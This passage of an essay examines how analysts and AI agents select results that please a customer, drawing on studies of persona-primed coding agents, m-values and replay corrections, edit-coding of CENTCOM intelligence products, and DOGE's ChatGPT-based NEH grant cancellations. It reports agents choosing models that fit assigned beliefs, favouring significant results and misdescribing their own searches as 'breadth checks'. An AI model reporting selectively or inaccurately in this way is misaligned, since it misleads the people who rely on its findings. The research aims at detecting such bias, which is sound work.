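A social science experiment attempted this control. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses data from the experiment, in which 158 researchers in 71 teams stated their position on immigration policy and then analysed the same data to find out whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. A working paper on the experiment, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (Borjas and Breznau), reports that pro-immigration teams estimated more positive effects and anti-immigration teams more negative ones, across 1,253 regression models. The participants also scored one another's methods. Teams with strong views on either side got lower scores, and their lower-rated models contributed to the gap between the two sides' estimates. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that better methods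 led teams to the results that suited their politics.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute the gap in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the published numbers but traced them to a coding error, which had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is still a good model for the control, but weak evidence that ideology biased the findings.

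### A hundred analyses and one report

AI agents make selection easier to study because they can log everything they try. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, each agent fitted a hundred statistical models and reported one. One of the four questions studied concerned immigration and the welfare state. The others were whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposite, which made 160 reports in total. The agents ran on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

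On all four questions, the agents on the two sides reported different results that fitted their beliefs. For immigration, the average gap between the two sides' estimates was 0.020, which is 72 per cent of the 0.028 gap among 42 human teams with a stated position. The human figure comes from the experiment that Borjas and Breznau analysed and may share its coding problem, but the gap between the agents does not depend on the human figure.

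The agents exaggerated the statistical strength of their results more than the size of the effects. On the Z scale, which divides an estimate by its standard error, Miao and colleagues report a gap of 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams, although a later check of their own figure puts the agents' gap at 4.2. They also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still reached opposite conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. As in the best-of-five calculation, random variation produced results for both sides, and each reported the ones it favoured.

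Reviewers had trouble seeing anything wrong. They read a structured summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a published paper's account, and judged whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer built on a different model, GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 reports and treated the two sides about equally. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics rated each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31. The human reviewers agreed only modestly (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement), so another panel might have passed a different number.

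An analysis passed if a competent researcher could defend it. It didn't have to be the best of the hundred, so an agent could reject 50 better analyses in favor of one the customer would welcome, and that one could still pass. The blind ratings described above would be a stricter test, because the raters would compare the chosen option with the rejected ones.

### Exploration and selection

Miao and colleagues measure exploration as the change in the gap between the two sides' average estimates from round 1 to round 10, the last round. Selection is the change in the gap from round 10 to the final reports. If the gap were 1 point in round 1, 7 in round 10 and 12 in the final reports, exploration would account for 6 points and selection for 5. In the experiment, exploration and selection were both substantial on every question.

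The agents saw their earlier results before each new round. In the logs, two agents with opposite beliefs reacted differently to nearly the same result, a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained it and decided to control for them next. That suspicion was reasonable, but the agent might not have looked for a flaw in a positive result. The pro-immigration agents also had 2.2 times the odds of measuring immigration by yearly flows, which tended to give positive results, and were less likely to use the total immigrant population, which tended to give negative ones.

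The amounts attributed to selection and exploration depend on the baseline. An agent could report any of its hundred models, including one from round 2, yet the calculation compares its choice only with the average of round 10. If the gap in the example grew steadily from 1 point in round 1 to 7 in round 10, its average over all ten rounds would be 4. With that average as the baseline, selection would account for 8 points and exploration for 3. This second calculation is the right one for an inspector who wants to know how far a choice departed from the available options.

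The prompts may also have enlarged both parts. They did not instruct the agent to reach a particular result, but each round began with a reminder to recall "your perspective on this research question", and both opposing personas included an instruction to trust its own judgement about which findings mattered. An analyst would not get such a reminder before each query unless her manager gave one.

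Not every agent explores in the direction it prefers. Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to pick the result closest to a hypothesis about immigration that predicted negative estimates. The share of fitted estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent for Claude Code and from 23.4 to 24.7 per cent for Codex, but both changes were within the margin of error. One Claude Code run loosened its threshold and cited a result with a p-value of 0.10 as "the largest negative point estimate". An inspector should therefore compare what a run tried with what it reported, and then with how it described the result.

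### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. For a reported result t₀ it is

m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t₀) and Pr(T ≥ t₀),

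where T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from all those without major errors. If 2 per cent of such analyses give a result as high as the reported one or higher, m is 0.04. The doubling treats unusually high and unusually low results alike. If a reported result is itself a random draw, every value of m between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so many small values in a set of reports suggest that people did not choose at random.

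Nobody can list all reasonable analyses, so the researchers estimate the distribution with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas with opposite beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data, and the system logs every model they fit.
3. Reviewing agents criticise and repair each analysis, and a separate review discards those with major errors.
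4. The remaining results form the reference distribution, and the reported result gets its m-value from its position there.

For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 models at a cost of about $100, and 4,392 of the models survived. The middle 95 per cent had Z values from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly negative finding or a clearly positive one. Of 897 results that human teams had reported, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected from random choice. Among the human teams' statistically significant results, the share was 40 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent among the agents' significant results.

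These figures are consistent with selective reporting, as the researchers say, but they don't prove it. A careful team doesn't choose at random from all the analyses it could have run, and it may have good reasons for using an unusual method. So the m-value needs the same control for quality as the ranking of drafts does.

The m-value also depends on who supplies the reference distribution. In the weapons case, suppose neutral drafts average 45 per cent with a standard deviation of 8. A draft at 63 then has an m-value of 0.024. Now suppose only a third of the reference drafts are neutral. Another third come from a persona convinced that the programme is active, and average 55. The rest come from a persona convinced that it is not, and average 35. The m-value of the same draft rises to 0.11, so it no longer looks unusual. An agency that wanted to clear a paper could do so by adding drafts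 from such personas to the reference set.

The procedure may also work less well with newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with corrected data. They got similar results with Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna no agent on either side reported a significant result that matched its belief. If personas no longer change what agents try, the procedure won't reveal the analyses that a person with strong views might have run.

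### Replaying the agent's choice

Gunsilius and colleagues measure selection without listing the alternatives. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice, and set every effect to zero. They then asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result in 54 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 and GPT-6-Luna in 98. With 18 independent tests and no real effects, at least one result would be significant 60 per cent of the time, and the agents could also vary the subgroup and the regression.

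Each analysis was sound on its own. On fresh data with no effect, the agents' programs gave significant results 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of the time, close to the 5 per cent that a valid test should give. The error came from choosing the analysis after looking at the results.

To correct for it, the researchers reset the agent and replay it on parts of the data. The original run produces an analysis, its code and a p-value, called u. The researchers draw random subsamples and run the original code on each, which takes little compute. They then sort the subsamples into those where the analysis looks at least as strong as it did originally and those where it looks weaker. Finally, they give a fresh agent the original prompt on each of several hundred subsamples from both groups and record how often it picks the same analysis again.

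The selection multiplier, λ, is the probability that the agent picks the analysis when it looks at least this strong, divided by the probability that it picks it at all. If there is no real effect, a valid test gives a p-value of u or less with probability u. By Bayes' rule, the probability of such a p-value among the cases where the agent picks the analysis is u × λ, and this is the corrected p-value. If a₁ is how often the agent picks the analysis again in the strong group and a₀ how often in the weak group,

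corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

The researchers applied this method to a well-known dataset on fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. When asked for the most statistically compelling finding, GPT-6-Luna reported that the rise had added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. In the replays, it chose the same analysis in 143 of 1,135 subsamples where the result looked strong (12.6 per cent) and 133 of 1,850 where it looked weaker (7.2 per cent). The multiplier is 1.72, which raises the p-value to 0.043. That is still just below the usual 0.05 threshold, though the upper limit of the corrected value is 0.052.

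On the simulated data with no effects, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98 per cent to 5.1 per cent. But when the researchers added a real effect, the corrected test detected it 50 per cent of the time, whereas a test fixed in advance would have detected it 79 per cent of the time.

An agent's own account is a poor way to detect selection. In a further application to the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna described its comparison of six outcomes as a "breadth check", yet it was 2.42 times as likely to pick an analysis when the result was significant as it was overall. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but they counted only the tests that this particular dataset had led them to try. That count ranged from 6 to 194 across replays of one agent. In the simulations, the agents never returned the corrected p-value with the finding.

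The immigration example also shows that the multiplier and the m-value measure different things. The prompt came from a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted a compelling finding for a policy brief. The agent led with a negative effect because that estimate was the clearest. The estimate's m-value was an unremarkable 0.23, although the multiplier showed strong selection. The agent had favoured a clear result over one that its client would welcome. It chose the same analysis 13 times in 20 reruns with this prompt, and 11 times with an anti-immigration version.

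A high multiplier shows a preference for strong results, which may have nothing to do with the customer. To find out whether the customer matters, an investigator would have to compare replays run with and without the description of the customer. A customer who hopes to hear that there is no effect benefits from a preference for weak results, which gives a multiplier below 1.

The method is also hard to apply to most intelligence assessments because it needs a p-value and many independent units, such as restaurants or survey respondents. Analysts cannot draw a random subsample from evidence such as two photographs, one human source and an intercepted budget.

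### The model's choice and the analyst's

Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the person fixes the prompt before seeing the data and doesn't revise it in light of the results. They leave out human selection because they cannot replay the human. Their correction therefore covers what the agent does inside a run, but not selection by an analyst who runs the agent several times and keeps one answer.

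That omission is a serious problem for tracing a customer's preference. Suppose an analyst puts ten separate questions to an agent, none of which has a real effect behind it, and the correction holds the false-positive rate for each question at exactly 5 per cent. If she reports only the smallest corrected p-value, she will still have a significant finding 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

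The biases from the two kinds of selection can also add up. Suppose that in each run the model considers five estimates with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 8, and reports the highest. The analyst runs it five times and uses the highest of the five reports, so her draft contains the highest of 25 estimates. On average, it will be 15.7 points too high. The model's choices account for 9.3 of those points and the analyst's for the other 6.4. If the system kept only the log of the winning run, an inspector would see one high estimate among four ordinary ones and attribute all 15.7 points to the model.

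| | Model chooses inside one run | Analyst chooses across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rejected options are | In the log of that run | In the logs of the other runs, if the system kept them |
| How to replay the choice | Reset the model and run it again | Give the same drafts to other analysts |
| How to neutralise the preference | Remove the customer from the model's context | Let someone who doesn't know the customer choose |

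An investigator can also calculate a multiplier for the analyst's choice. He gives the five drafts to two groups of analysts and tells only one group the adviser's view. If 40 per cent of that group and 20 per cent of the other choose the draft at 63, knowing her view doubled the chance of that choice. As with the other experiments on people, the result describes analysts in general.

*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) calls an analyst's selection among the model's outputs "invisible forking". With an AI assistant, a new statistical specification takes seconds instead of hours, so people try more of them and the selection becomes more severe. In one example, an analyst tries a series of specifications and ends with one restricted to continuously enrolled members, which shows a 9 per cent reduction with a p-value of 0.01. The paper argues that hiding such a search used to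 take effort, whereas prompting an assistant leaves no auditable record by default. This probably overstates the contrast, because human researchers have rarely recorded the specifications they discarded either. An assistant does make a long search faster, though, and an agency can set it to save every step.

Analysts also tend to reword a query between runs, which makes it hard to tell a loaded query from selection. If the model answers "possibly" and the analyst rewords the query until it answers "likely", her preference influenced both the wording and the decision to stop. The one-in-five benchmark no longer applies, because the drafts come from different queries and a later query may be better. The investigator can rerun each version many times and compare the average answers. If the averages are the same, the rewording had no effect and the analyst was in effect rerunning one query until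 she got a high answer. If the last version has a higher average, the wording contributed too.

Specifying the question precisely doesn't remove the opportunity to select among outputs. Bertran and colleagues told every AI analyst which quantity to estimate. For one dataset, on television news and political views, the runs that passed their audit still disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. They recommend publishing the prompts and the whole distribution of results. An intelligence paper could do something similar in one line by stating that five drafts gave estimates from 46 to 63 per cent. An agency could also decide in advance to use the median draft. The analyst would then sometimes have to start from a worse draft, and she could still discard all five and ask again.

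### When the discarded drafts are gone

If the agency kept the query and the chosen draft but deleted the others, an inspector can still rerun the query to generate replacements. In the invented case, the reruns average 53 per cent with a standard deviation of about 6.3. The chosen draft, at 63, is higher than about 94 per cent of them. An analyst who asked only once would get a draft that high about one time in eighteen, and one who took the highest of five would get one that high about one time in four. A single draft's rank among the reruns therefore can't show how many drafts the analyst generated.

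A series of reports can reveal selection. Without selection, the chosen drafts should average the 50th percentile of their reruns. The best of n drafts falls on average at n/(n + 1), which is the 83rd percentile for five drafts. If the chosen drafts in eight reports average the 83rd percentile or higher, the inspector has good evidence of selection, because chance alone would produce an average that high only about once in 4,000 such series. The inspector doesn't need to see any rejected drafts.

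Comparing the chosen draft with reruns works only with the same version of the model and the complete context. If the developer has updated the model so that it writes lower figures, every old draft will look high by comparison. Reruns are also of little use for judging quality. Raters can say whether the chosen draft was better than a typical rerun, but not whether the analyst passed over a better draft, because nobody knows which drafts she saw.

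If the model is no longer available, the inspector can build a reference distribution from other models, as Agentic Bootstrap does with personas. If the paper falls far outside that distribution, the original model may have been biased, the analyst may have selected among its outputs, or both may have known the subject better than the other models. If the chosen draft is also missing, as with the early versions of the police reporting software, the inspector can't separate selection from editing. For example, a final figure of 70 could come from a heavily rewritten draft at 50 or an unedited draft at 70.

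## Reading the edits between the model's draft and the final text

If both the chosen draft and the finished paper survive, an investigator can compare them and list every change people made. Investigators will soon have plenty to compare, since Semafor reports that the CIA expects to have its AI coworkers in place within two years.

The size of a change doesn't reliably show how much it matters. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" adds two letters and reverses the judgement, while an editor can rewrite a whole paragraph and leave the judgement the same. Somebody has to read each change and decide in which direction it shifts the conclusion.

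### Coding each change

The investigator first divides the edits into separate changes, using rules fixed beforehand. A sentence moved from the second paragraph to a footnote counts as one change, not as a deletion and an addition. The investigator leaves out spelling and grammar corrections, and lists separately any information that arrived after the draft, since an editor who adds this morning's intercept is updating the paper.

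At least two coders who don't know who the customer is then read both versions of each changed passage, with enough of the surrounding text to understand it. They see the versions in random order, so they can't tell which is the draft. They say which version makes the programme look more active, or that there is no difference. Someone else then works out whether each edit moved the text toward the customer's preference. A "more active" edit moves it toward the adviser's preference, but away from that of a customer who hopes the programme is dead. Coders who had to decide whether an edit "favours the adviser" would need to know her view, and might then read it into the edits.

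Probability words are the easiest changes to measure, because Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), assigns a percentage range to each. If the editor changes the draft's "roughly even chance" (45 to 55 per cent) that the programme is active to "likely" (55 to 80), the midpoint rises from 50 to 67.5 per cent, and the odds from 1 to 1 to about 2 to 1. By Bayes' rule, new evidence would justify that shift only if it were about twice as probable with an active programme as with a closed one. If no evidence arrived between the versions, the editor needs another reason, such as that the draft gave too little weight to the human source.

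The midpoints are only a convention. Both writers may have meant 55 per cent, or they may have meant 45 and 80. Words also hide changes within a band. In the earlier example, the analyst raised 63 per cent to 75 and the reviewer cut it to 70, but all three are "likely". A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that very few of them used the directive's framework, although analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely". Coders should therefore record the change of word and treat the number as a rough estimate. "Possibly" isn't on the scale, and readers disagree about what it means, so a change from "possibly" to "probably" has no definite size.

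Other changes can matter as much without touching the probability.

| Kind of change | Model's draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "We have low confidence in this judgement." | "We have moderate confidence in this judgement." |
| Caveat | "A source whose access we cannot confirm says work has resumed." | "A source says work has resumed." |
| Alternative | "The equipment would suit a fertiliser plant equally well." | No mention of fertiliser |
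| Order | The intercepted budget is in the second paragraph. | The budget is in a footnote. |
| Headline | "Mixed evidence on weapons programme" | "New activity at weapons site" |

A confidence level describes how good the basis for a judgement is, and the directive forbids putting it in the same sentence as a probability. Whether a higher confidence level pleases the adviser depends on the judgement it belongs to. It does if the programme is judged "likely" to be active, but not if it is judged "unlikely" to be.

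The directive also calls for the main message up front, so an editor who moves the welcome finding to the first line can cite it. Deleting the fertiliser plant is harder to defend, because the same directive requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives. It helps to count each kind of change separately, because in a single total, ten small wording changes will outweigh one missing alternative that would have changed the reader's mind.

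### Forty-two edits out of sixty

Suppose that in several papers written for the adviser, the coders find 60 edits that affect how active the programme looks. Of these, 42 make it look more active, as she would like. If each edit were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 0.003.

This is not yet evidence of conformity, because the model's drafts may have been biased the other way. If the model habitually writes "roughly even chance" where the evidence supports "likely", a good editor who has never heard of the adviser will also mostly raise the estimates to correct that bias. To check, the investigator can ask readers who don't know the customer to estimate the probability from the evidence alone, and see whether the edits brought the text closer to their estimate.

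The calculation also treats the 60 edits as 60 separate decisions, but an editor who dislikes hedges may strike out ten of them for a single reason. If six editors made ten edits each, and edits by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the total grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8.

The 60 edits then carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the probability rises from 0.003 to roughly 0.07.

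The same editors' changes for other customers are a better benchmark than a coin toss, if some of those customers have no known view of the subject and others hope for the opposite answer. The table gives two invented outcomes, with 60 directional edits for each customer.

| What the editors believe the customer wants to hear | Edits toward "active", first outcome | Edits toward "active", second outcome |
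|---|---|---|
| The programme is active | 42 | 42 |
| No known preference | 41 | 27 |
| The programme is closed | 43 | 17 |

In the first outcome, the editors push upward for every customer, which suggests a house style or a fault in the model's drafts. In the second, the edits vary with the customer. If the edits were independent, a gap as large as the one between 42 and 27 would occur by chance only about six times in a thousand. Comparing each editor's work across customers also removes much of the effect of personal habits, since an editor who always deletes hedges will do so in all three rows.

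Editors' habits can strongly affect how much they change a draft. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) logged every keystroke while 297 people with a background in computer science edited abstracts of research papers. Some abstracts were the published versions and others were written by GPT-4o. The amount of editing varied little from one abstract to another, and the researchers attribute most of the variation to the editors' own styles. Editors who didn't know the source changed AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, by about 63 characters on average, although those with doctorates did the reverse. Editors also made fewer changes when they found a text easy to read. A light edit of a fluent draft is therefore weak evidence that the editor agreed with its conclusion. An investigator who compared model drafts for one customer with human drafts for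 another could also mistake a difference caused by the source of the drafts for one caused by the customer.

Papers for different customers also rest on different evidence. The drafts for the third customer may have overstated the case for an active programme, in which case the editors were right to tone them down. Giving editors the same draft and changing only the customer avoids this problem, but it requires an experiment.

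### An official count of edits

The Pentagon has compared drafts that people wrote with the final versions. In 2015 analysts at Central Command complained that their leaders were altering intelligence to make the campaign against Islamic State (ISIL) look more successful than it was. For the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017), investigators drew a random sample of 140 products from 1,301 and found both a first and a final version for 137 of them. They ignored grammar and new information, and counted a rewritten paragraph as one change. That left 223 changes, of which 60 affected the tone.

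Of those 60, 30 made ISIL look weaker and 15 made it look stronger. The other 15 were about the Iraqi forces, with 7 making them look stronger and 8 weaker. If the 45 changes about ISIL were coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would have a probability of about 0.04. But the investigators compared the average numbers of changes per product and found no significant difference at the 90 per cent confidence level, probably because the changes were not independent, since all 60 came from only 32 products.

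The investigators also judged the overall tone of each product, and this count gave the opposite result. They found that 9 products had become more favourable to ISIL between the first and final versions and 5 less favourable. The report calls this difference statistically significant, which is surprising because 14 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 42 per cent of the time. Anyone who codes edits should decide in advance whether to count single changes or whole products.

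The review had other weaknesses as a test of conformity. Its coders worked for the office investigating the complaint and presumably knew what it alleged. They did not compare these edits with the same leaders' edits on subjects where the command had less at stake. The records were also poor, so investigators could establish who had changed the tone, or at what level, for only 9 of the 32 products, and the reason for only one.

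*Department of Defense Office of Inspector General Report of Investigation on Allegations* (Fine, 2017) is the acting inspector general's testimony to Congress. In it, Fine called the results of the count mixed and said his office had found no systematic or intentional distortion. A Joint Task Force of the House of Representatives had earlier reached a harsher interim conclusion. It compared Central Command's products with the judgements of the command's senior analysts and found the products "consistently more optimistic", according to HSToday, a homeland-security news site.

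The two findings are partly compatible, because the Inspector General's office also concluded that some analysts had censored themselves by never submitting assessments they thought their leaders would dislike. Counting edits can't reveal a slant that was already in the first draft. A loaded query to a model has the same effect, because the model's draft is already slanted when editors receive it and they have little to change.

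### Checking the unwelcome draft harder

An editor can also bias a paper by leaving a draft unchanged. Some analysts at Central Command said that reports of Iraqi failure or ISIL success drew close questioning and demands for more sources, while good news was approved quickly. Their leaders replied that they applied the same standard to both. Of the 82 analysts interviewed, 21 believed that bad news faced a higher burden of proof and 22 that it needed more sources. The Department of Defense Inspector General reports these as 26 and 27 per cent, but investigators had not specifically asked 34 of the 82 about either point. Among the 48 they did ask, the shares were about 44 and 46 per cent.

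A rule that sounds neutral can produce unequal scrutiny. Gregory Ryckman, the vice director of intelligence, wrote that an analyst should "NEVER include a comment on these types of ISF [Iraqi Security Forces] actions" without confirmation from the forward headquarters, though he later softened this to "VERY SELDOM". American troops were training the Iraqi forces and may have been quicker to confirm Iraqi successes than failures.

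To see how this bends the analysis, suppose a model writes 100 drafts on questions where the customer's view is known. Half overstate the probability of the answer she wants by 10 points, and half understate it by 10. The editor checks the unwelcome drafts hard and corrects 40 of the 50, but he corrects only 10 of the 50 welcome ones. That leaves 40 papers too high and 10 too low, so the average lean toward the customer is

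(40 × 10 − 10 × 10) / 100 = 3 points.

Every edit he made brought a paper closer to the evidence. The papers were still biased toward the customer's preferences, because he missed 30 corrections that he would have made if he had checked the drafts the customer would welcome as carefully as the others.

To test whether editors scrutinise drafts more closely when the customer would dislike the answer, an investigator can have coders who don't know the customer classify the drafts from a set of papers by which answer they favour. He can then compare how often each editor changed the welcome and unwelcome drafts, how long the editor spent on them and how many extra sources the editor requested. The coders should also rate the sourcing, because the unwelcome drafts may have been weaker. A stricter test is to plant equally serious errors in both kinds of draft and count how many the editors catch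 in each.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied when people accept an AI's mistakes. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. One group only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so it missed more errors but was no less accurate overall. The study did not compare welcome findings with unwelcome ones.

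A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect. People who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did. The researchers knew the attitudes of fewer than half the participants and could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the two groups may explain this.

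The workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required them to understand the rules about which emissions count. An editor of an intelligence paper will probably also notice a wrong date more easily than a "likely" that the evidence doesn't support.

The result on effort suggests how unequal scrutiny could arise unintentionally. If an editor has to justify lowering a welcome estimate but can raise it without comment, fewer editors will lower it. An agency could require the same written justification for raising an estimate as for lowering it.

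### Whose idea the edit was

An edit history attributes each change to the person who typed it, even though the model may have suggested it. For example, an analyst might ask whether a programme is active, and the model might end its answer by offering to set out the evidence that the programme has resumed. If she accepts, the log records a loaded query in her words. The model may also suggest a firmer headline on Monday, which she types into the paper on Tuesday.

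In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) present CoTrace, their system for following such influence across the turns of a conversation. CoTrace uses a language model to split each message into small actions, such as making a request or supplying text. It also lists the requirements the finished work should meet, such as including a rest stop after lunch in a day's itinerary, and records who created, revised or deleted each one. The language model then judges whether each earlier action led directly to the requirement, influenced it indirectly or had nothing to do with it. Each judgement gives an influence score, and a speaker's contribution to a requirement is the sum of the scores for their actions.

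In 638 real conversations, the models did 11 to 26 per cent of the shaping of goals, and their share was larger for detailed requirements than for overall aims. The researchers also examined a small sample of requirements that users had created under a model's indirect influence. In 60 per cent of these cases, the user was responding to a piece of work or other material the model had supplied, much as an analyst does when reading a draft and asking for a crisper version.

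CoTrace uses a model to infer links from the transcript, rather than replaying the conversation. Manual checks put the links' accuracy above 90 per cent, but even where a link is plausible, the user might have made the same request anyway. To test this for the weapons paper, an investigator could give other analysts the conversation up to the loaded query, include the model's offer for only half of them, and compare what they ask next.

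The researchers also tested how seeing a trace affects people's view of their own work. Ten participants planned a trip with a model, rated each side's contribution from 1 to 5, then looked at the trace and rated again. Their ratings of their own part in carrying out the work fell by 1.8 points on average. Ratings of their own part in setting the goals rose by only 0.2 on average, but individual ratings moved by 1.0 point, up or down.

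With ten participants and no objectively correct ratings, the study can't show that the second ratings were more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have anchored on the scores they saw. Either way, the first ratings were not firm knowledge, since seeing the trace was enough to shift them by almost half the scale.

An analyst's account of a paper she finished six months ago deserves even less weight. She may sincerely remember a judgement as her own when the model proposed it, or attribute to the model a phrase that came from her query. An investigator should take her account before showing her the log or any scores, and keep it separate from what she says afterwards. Her account is more useful for things the log doesn't contain, such as whether a colleague told her what the adviser wanted to hear.

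### The supervisor's edits

The supervisor's review is another round of editing, often by someone who knows the customer better than the analyst does. A supervisor may brief the customer in person and see which papers annoy her. The supervisor's changes should be counted separately because they can cancel out the analyst's.

A supervisor who makes few edits may still influence the analysis. At Central Command, leaders often edited at night, when the analysts who had written the drafts were off shift, and seldom explained their changes, so analysts drew their own conclusions. One division leader told investigators that after enough rebukes from a three-star officer, people start to think "maybe we just need to re-approach how we're saying it". Once analysts expect a change, they make it themselves, and a preference that reached them through the supervisor appears in the edit history as their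 own.

Unexplained edits can also make innocent changes look like conformity. One complainant said leaders would change "retreat" to "relocated" in products about Iraqi forces. The leaders said they wanted standard military terms and less emotional language. If editors wrote a one-line reason beside each substantive change, an investigator would have something to test, though an editor may sincerely write "crisper" without noticing that a customer's preference influenced the change.

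If an analyst's own edits start to favour the customer soon after a new supervisor arrives, and those of colleagues whose supervisor stayed do not, the new supervisor is a likely source of the change. Other events around the same time can make this comparison unreliable. The new leaders reached Central Command in May and June 2014, and Mosul fell to ISIL that June, which changed both the analysts' subject and their workload.

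An agency can make a cleaner comparison by first sending each draft to a reviewer who doesn't know who the customer is. He lists the corrections and extra sources he would require, and seals the list before the usual supervisor begins her review. Comparing his requests with hers over many papers will show whether she demands more of drafts the customer would not welcome. In a small office where everyone can guess the customer from the subject, the agency would have to bring in a reviewer from elsewhere, who may know too little about the subject to judge the sourcing.

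## A documented case: ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds historical research, archives, museum projects and documentaries. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two staffers in their twenties from President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), chose which grants to cancel, partly using ChatGPT. Scholarly associations and grantees sued, and the spreadsheets, emails and testimony they obtained let outsiders follow the process stage by stage. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no authority to make them (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

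On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "to the maximum extent allowed by law", so nobody had to guess the general preference. Fox and Cavanaugh were carrying out an instruction, which makes this directed rather than anticipatory conformity.

The case is still instructive because the order did not define DEI, so somebody had to guess which grants the president would count as DEI. According to the plaintiffs' brief, the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Cavanaugh testified that he had learned what his job required partly from his manager and partly by intuition. An analyst who guesses at a minister's wishes does much the same with less information, but her files would probably contain less explicit evidence of it. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government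 by AI*, Ascher (2026) calls evidence as blunt as DOGE's exchanges with ChatGPT extremely rare in constitutional cases.

### A second look at the grants staff had cleared

NEH staff had begun reviewing grants before DOGE arrived. On 13 March 2025, Wolfson, the agency's assistant chair, sent Fox and Cavanaugh a spreadsheet in an email titled *historical review of grants*. In it, programme directors had commented on every grant since January 2021 and rated its connection with DEI and related subjects high, medium or low, or marked it "N/A".

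Fox had already made his own list. He had searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", but not "white" or "heterosexual", and sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He admitted under oath that these labels were subjective. He also testified that he later discarded the list, although he emailed it to himself on the day he finished sending the termination notices. The plaintiffs filed the spreadsheet as *Craziest Grants* (2026). Whether or not Fox used it, it shows which grants he disliked before ChatGPT assessed them.

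He then accepted the staff's judgement on the grants they had flagged and marked them all as DEI, including some they had rated only medium or low. He used ChatGPT on the grants they had marked "N/A", in order, he testified, to "isolate" more grants "to terminate". Grants the staff had cleared therefore got a second examination, but nothing in the process would have corrected a grant they had wrongly flagged. This biased the results toward labelling grants as DEI.

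### "At all"

Fox sent ChatGPT 1,162 descriptions with a fixed prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Each answer had to be under 120 characters and start with "Yes" or "No", followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and testified that he didn't know what the model understood by it.

The president's order asked agencies to list grantees paid to "provide or advance" DEI, and NEH's chief information officer had asked staff which grants promoted it. Fox asked ChatGPT the much broader question of whether each grant related to DEI at all. A history of segregation relates to DEI on almost any reading but need not promote it. When staff wrote "N/A" and ChatGPT wrote "Yes", both may have correctly answered the question they were given, but Fox let ChatGPT's answer overrule the staff's.

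The required format made a considered answer less likely. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so unless it reasoned beforehand, ChatGPT gave its verdict first and then wrote an explanation to fit. The 120-character limit also left little room to say that a project touched on race but did not advocate a policy. ChatGPT had only the short descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh had little more, since they didn't read the applications or look at the projects' websites.

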